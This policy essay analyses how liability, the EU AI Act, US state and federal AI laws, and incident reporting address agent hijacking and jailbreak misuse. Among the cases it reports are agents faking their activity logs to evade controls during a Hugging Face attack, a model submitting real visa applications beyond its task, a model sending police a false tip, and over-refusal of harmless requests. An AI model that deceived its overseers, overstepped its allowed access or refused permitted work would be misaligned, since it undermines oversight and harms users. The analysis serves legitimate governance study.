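Liability makes a company pay after it has harmed someone, while a safety rule sets what the company must do beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four tests for choosing between them: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. By these tests, contracts and liability suit most losses from hijacking, provided buyers can tell which models are safe. The case for regulation is stronger for misuse, but most existing rules protect third parties only from catastrophes.

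### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of the tests into a formula. A company that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(ℓ, y)

As before, p(x) is the chance of an accident, ℓ is the loss and y is the company's assets. The chance that the victim sues is q, and min(ℓ, y) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. Suppose one defrauded pensioner in fifty sued the developer and won. Each $20,000 loss would then cost the developer $400 on average, so it wouldn't pay $500 for a precaution certain to prevent one.

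A safety rule avoids this problem because the company has to take the required care whether or not anyone sues. But the regulator in Shavell's model can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that suits the average. For example, requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would waste time if the agent only files newsletters, and might be too weak if the agent changes patients' doses.

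Shavell therefore generally favours using both safety rules and liability. The government can set a lower standard than it would with the rule alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the rule requires. If victims hardly ever sue, or companies have very little to lose, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the rule.

| Test | Hijacking that harms deployers and users | Misuse that harms third parties |
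|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The deployer, which knows what its agent can access | Governments for some weapons; nobody has a clear advantage for fraud |
| Could the company pay? | Usually, except for small deployers that hold many records | Yes for a single fraud, no for a disaster |
| Would victims sue? | Sometimes, since they know their supplier, but contracts limit what they can claim | Rarely, since they seldom learn that a model was involved |
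| What would regulation cost? | A lot, because there are so many deployers to supervise | Less, because few companies train the most capable models |

Lawsuits are expensive too. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. It also notes that liability may be unnecessary when customers know the risks of each product. Telling the accountants how easily a stranger could hijack each assistant could therefore serve some of the purposes of a lawsuit for much less money.

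It is less clear whether ordinary fraud calls for safety rules set in advance. Victims rarely sue, which favours such rules, but a regulator would have as much trouble as a developer recognising a fraudulent letter. Rules against helping with biological weapons are easier to write, partly because governments have secret intelligence about the threat.

### The European Union's two cybersecurity duties

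The EU AI Act addresses the two weaknesses in different places. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Planting an instruction that makes a clinic's AI assistant change a dose closely fits that description.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how easily someone could hijack it. The category includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It doesn't include an assistant that reads an accounting firm's email, even if the assistant can pay invoices and open every tax file. Article 15 therefore doesn't protect the firm or its clients.

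The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties will probably not protect the clinic's patients until the August 2028 date.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a group identified mainly by how much computing was used to train the models. Developers must test these models with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An official code of practice lists four risks for developers to look at in particular, which mainly endanger third parties: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

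These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Act's rules on misuse of the most powerful models are in force, but its main rule on hijacking is not.

Both sets of duties mention cybersecurity, but they protect different things. For a general-purpose model, cybersecurity means protecting the model itself, for example from theft of its weights. A developer could guard the weights perfectly and still sell a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email. Simulated attacks might reveal that weakness, but the code's four risks give the developer more reason to test whether the model could help someone make weapons.

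### Catastrophe thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, described it as unusual because it regulates developers rather than the businesses that deploy AI. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

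A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI-related scams reported to the FBI in 2025 cost victims $893 million, which would fall short of the $1 billion threshold even if they were counted as a single incident. The man who used Claude to extort 17 organisations would have collected about $8.5 million if each had paid $500,000. Hijackers who stole $40,000 from each of 10,000 accounting firms would cause $400 million in damage, also below the threshold.

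SB 53 may still help some of these victims, because a filter that prevents a catastrophic cyberattack may also prevent an attack on one hospital. But a developer could comply without addressing fraud or hijacking. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models, while SB 53 relies on written policies and reports.

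The attack on Hugging Face also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if somebody is killed or injured, and nobody was. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so one could argue that OpenAI had a duty to report.

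State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53 but now wants a tougher version, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. That wording could have covered incidents that had not yet hurt anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

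New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Faster reports could help the state warn an attacker's other targets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with a similar one in Illinois and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But none of them was written to help a business that uses AI, such as an accounting firm, find out which model is hardest to hijack.

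### Two federal drafts

Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block dangerous models. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relying on reporting by Politico, describes a threshold much like California's. A model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from the model creating or releasing a biological weapon, evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack. Fraud is not on that list, so it would not qualify however much damage it caused.

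Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. If the evaluator saw the danger in the first week of a three-month assessment, the government might not hear of it for nearly three months.

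The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That rules out the crudest conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, as sellers' evaluators did under the European scheme that Anderson criticised. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

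A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would fine them up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, states could regulate the use and deployment of models but not their development. A state could, for example, require hospitals to limit what their agents may do, but it couldn't require developers to train models that resist hijacking. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum.

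### Voluntary commitments

CAISI began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led technical standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. This is the official effort most directly useful to deployers, because a common test would let the accountants compare products. Identity standards would help less against hijacking, since a hijacked agent can still prove who it is and whom it works for.

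On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they added deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

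The accord sets no deadline for the audits, and the published commitments do not specify whether auditors should check for hijacking, jailbreaking or both. An auditor could meet the commitments by examining only weapons safeguards, which would not help the accounting firm. The audits could help deployers if the companies published separate results for hijacking.

### Incident reports

The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports in October after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems during testing. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming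 a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

The task force called reporting "not optional", but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

A week after the demand, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's limits. Actions directed by the operator or by an attacker, for example through prompt injection, count as instructed, so a hijacking is not in itself a control incident. On this wording, a user jailbreaking an agent and telling it to attack a hospital is not one either. The guidance suits the attack on Hugging Face well, but a company that counted only control incidents would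 miss most of the harm that hijacking and jailbreaking cause.

The task force's demand is broader. Hoefer understands it to cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and an official is designing the process for reporting them. NIST's separate work on incidents also covers both attacks on AI systems and misuse of them.

Reporting deadlines help only once a company has noticed the problem. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have saved a few days at most, while better monitoring could have saved two months.

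Honest reports also create legal risk, because a court can use them to establish what a company knew and when. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbor that reduced fines would not harm third parties, but one that kept reports out of court would deprive them of evidence they could hardly get any other way.

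GovAI also wants companies to report near misses and incidents during testing, and independent investigators to examine the serious ones. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the industry.

### Matching the rule to the people at risk

Where buyers bear most of the loss, governments can start by requiring developers to publish hijacking results for each task, in the form suggested earlier for reports broken down by group. Large buyers can then set purchasing standards. For example, a government department could buy a model for its email agents only if an independent tester had tried to hijack it and the results met a stated minimum. A developer that improved its model to win that contract would probably sell the improved version to the accountants too.

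Disclosure is less effective when the buyer is a firm that holds other people's records, because the firm bears only part of the loss. A minimum rule could require such firms either to keep an agent that reads strangers' email away from client files or to limit the addresses it can write to. Each firm could choose, since it knows which would interfere less with its work.

Publishing jailbreak results helps third parties much less. The pensioner can't choose which model a fraudster uses, and a public ranking could help him pick the weakest one. She needs rules that make developers act. A regulator could require developers of hosted models to screen for help with weapons, investigate accounts that show signs of large-scale fraud, and block a published jailbreak within a set number of days. The regulator could check the last requirement fairly easily by trying the jailbreak.

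Incident reports would protect more outsiders if the reporting threshold were lower and applied to the total of related losses. For example, a developer might have to report when it learned that one user or technique had probably harmed 100 people or caused $1 million in losses. Banks and police could then warn people who had not yet lost anything. Such a rule would also have required Anthropic to report the activist who published a search engine of people's political opinions.

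A developer may also need to show that it could pay for the harm from a disaster, and compulsory insurance is one way to ensure that it can. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI, cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies take too little care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But insurers have few past AI disasters on which to base prices, so for now required safeguards are a safer choice than insurance alone.

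### Blurred categories, cost and refusals

Rules that treat hijacking and jailbreaking differently give companies a reason to argue about labels. Meta, for example, blamed an ordinary bug for the theft of Instagram accounts through its support assistant. If hijackings required a public report and bugs did not, a company would prefer to call such a case a bug. Rescorla adds that even accidents and attacks can be hard to tell apart, for instance when a user asks for something forbidden without knowing it is forbidden. A regulator can avoid much of this by basing duties on who was harmed and how badly, and asking about the technique only afterwards.

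Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If audits and reports cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.4% of revenue at a developer that earns $500 million and 20% at one that earns $10 million. The $500 million cutoff in SB 53 is a reasonable response, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before its revenue reached the cutoff, and so avoid the strictest duties.

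Safeguard rules can also make models less useful. A regulator that punishes dangerous answers but ignores mistaken refusals gives developers a reason to block whole subjects, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5. Rescorla points out that models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so honest users have a reason to try again. A safeguard that treats repeated attempts as an attack would then penalize users whose requests should have been answered the first time. Developers should therefore have to report how often their models refuse harmless requests and how often they answer dangerous ones, and the regulator should judge both figures.

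### Open-weight developers abroad

The EU's systemic-risk duties cover open-weight models and foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. But a developer with no staff or assets there could ignore a fine, and an order to withdraw a model wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. A court order under Anthropic's draft would have the same limits. None of the six companies that signed the White House accord is Chinese, although Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models.

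This weakens rules against misuse much more than rules against hijacking. A hospital that runs a Chinese model is still subject to its own country's law. Even without the developer's cooperation, its government can require it to test the model, limit the agent's permissions and report any theft. A fraudster who downloads the same model will ignore such rules, so protecting the pensioner from him would depend on later checks, such as her bank's.
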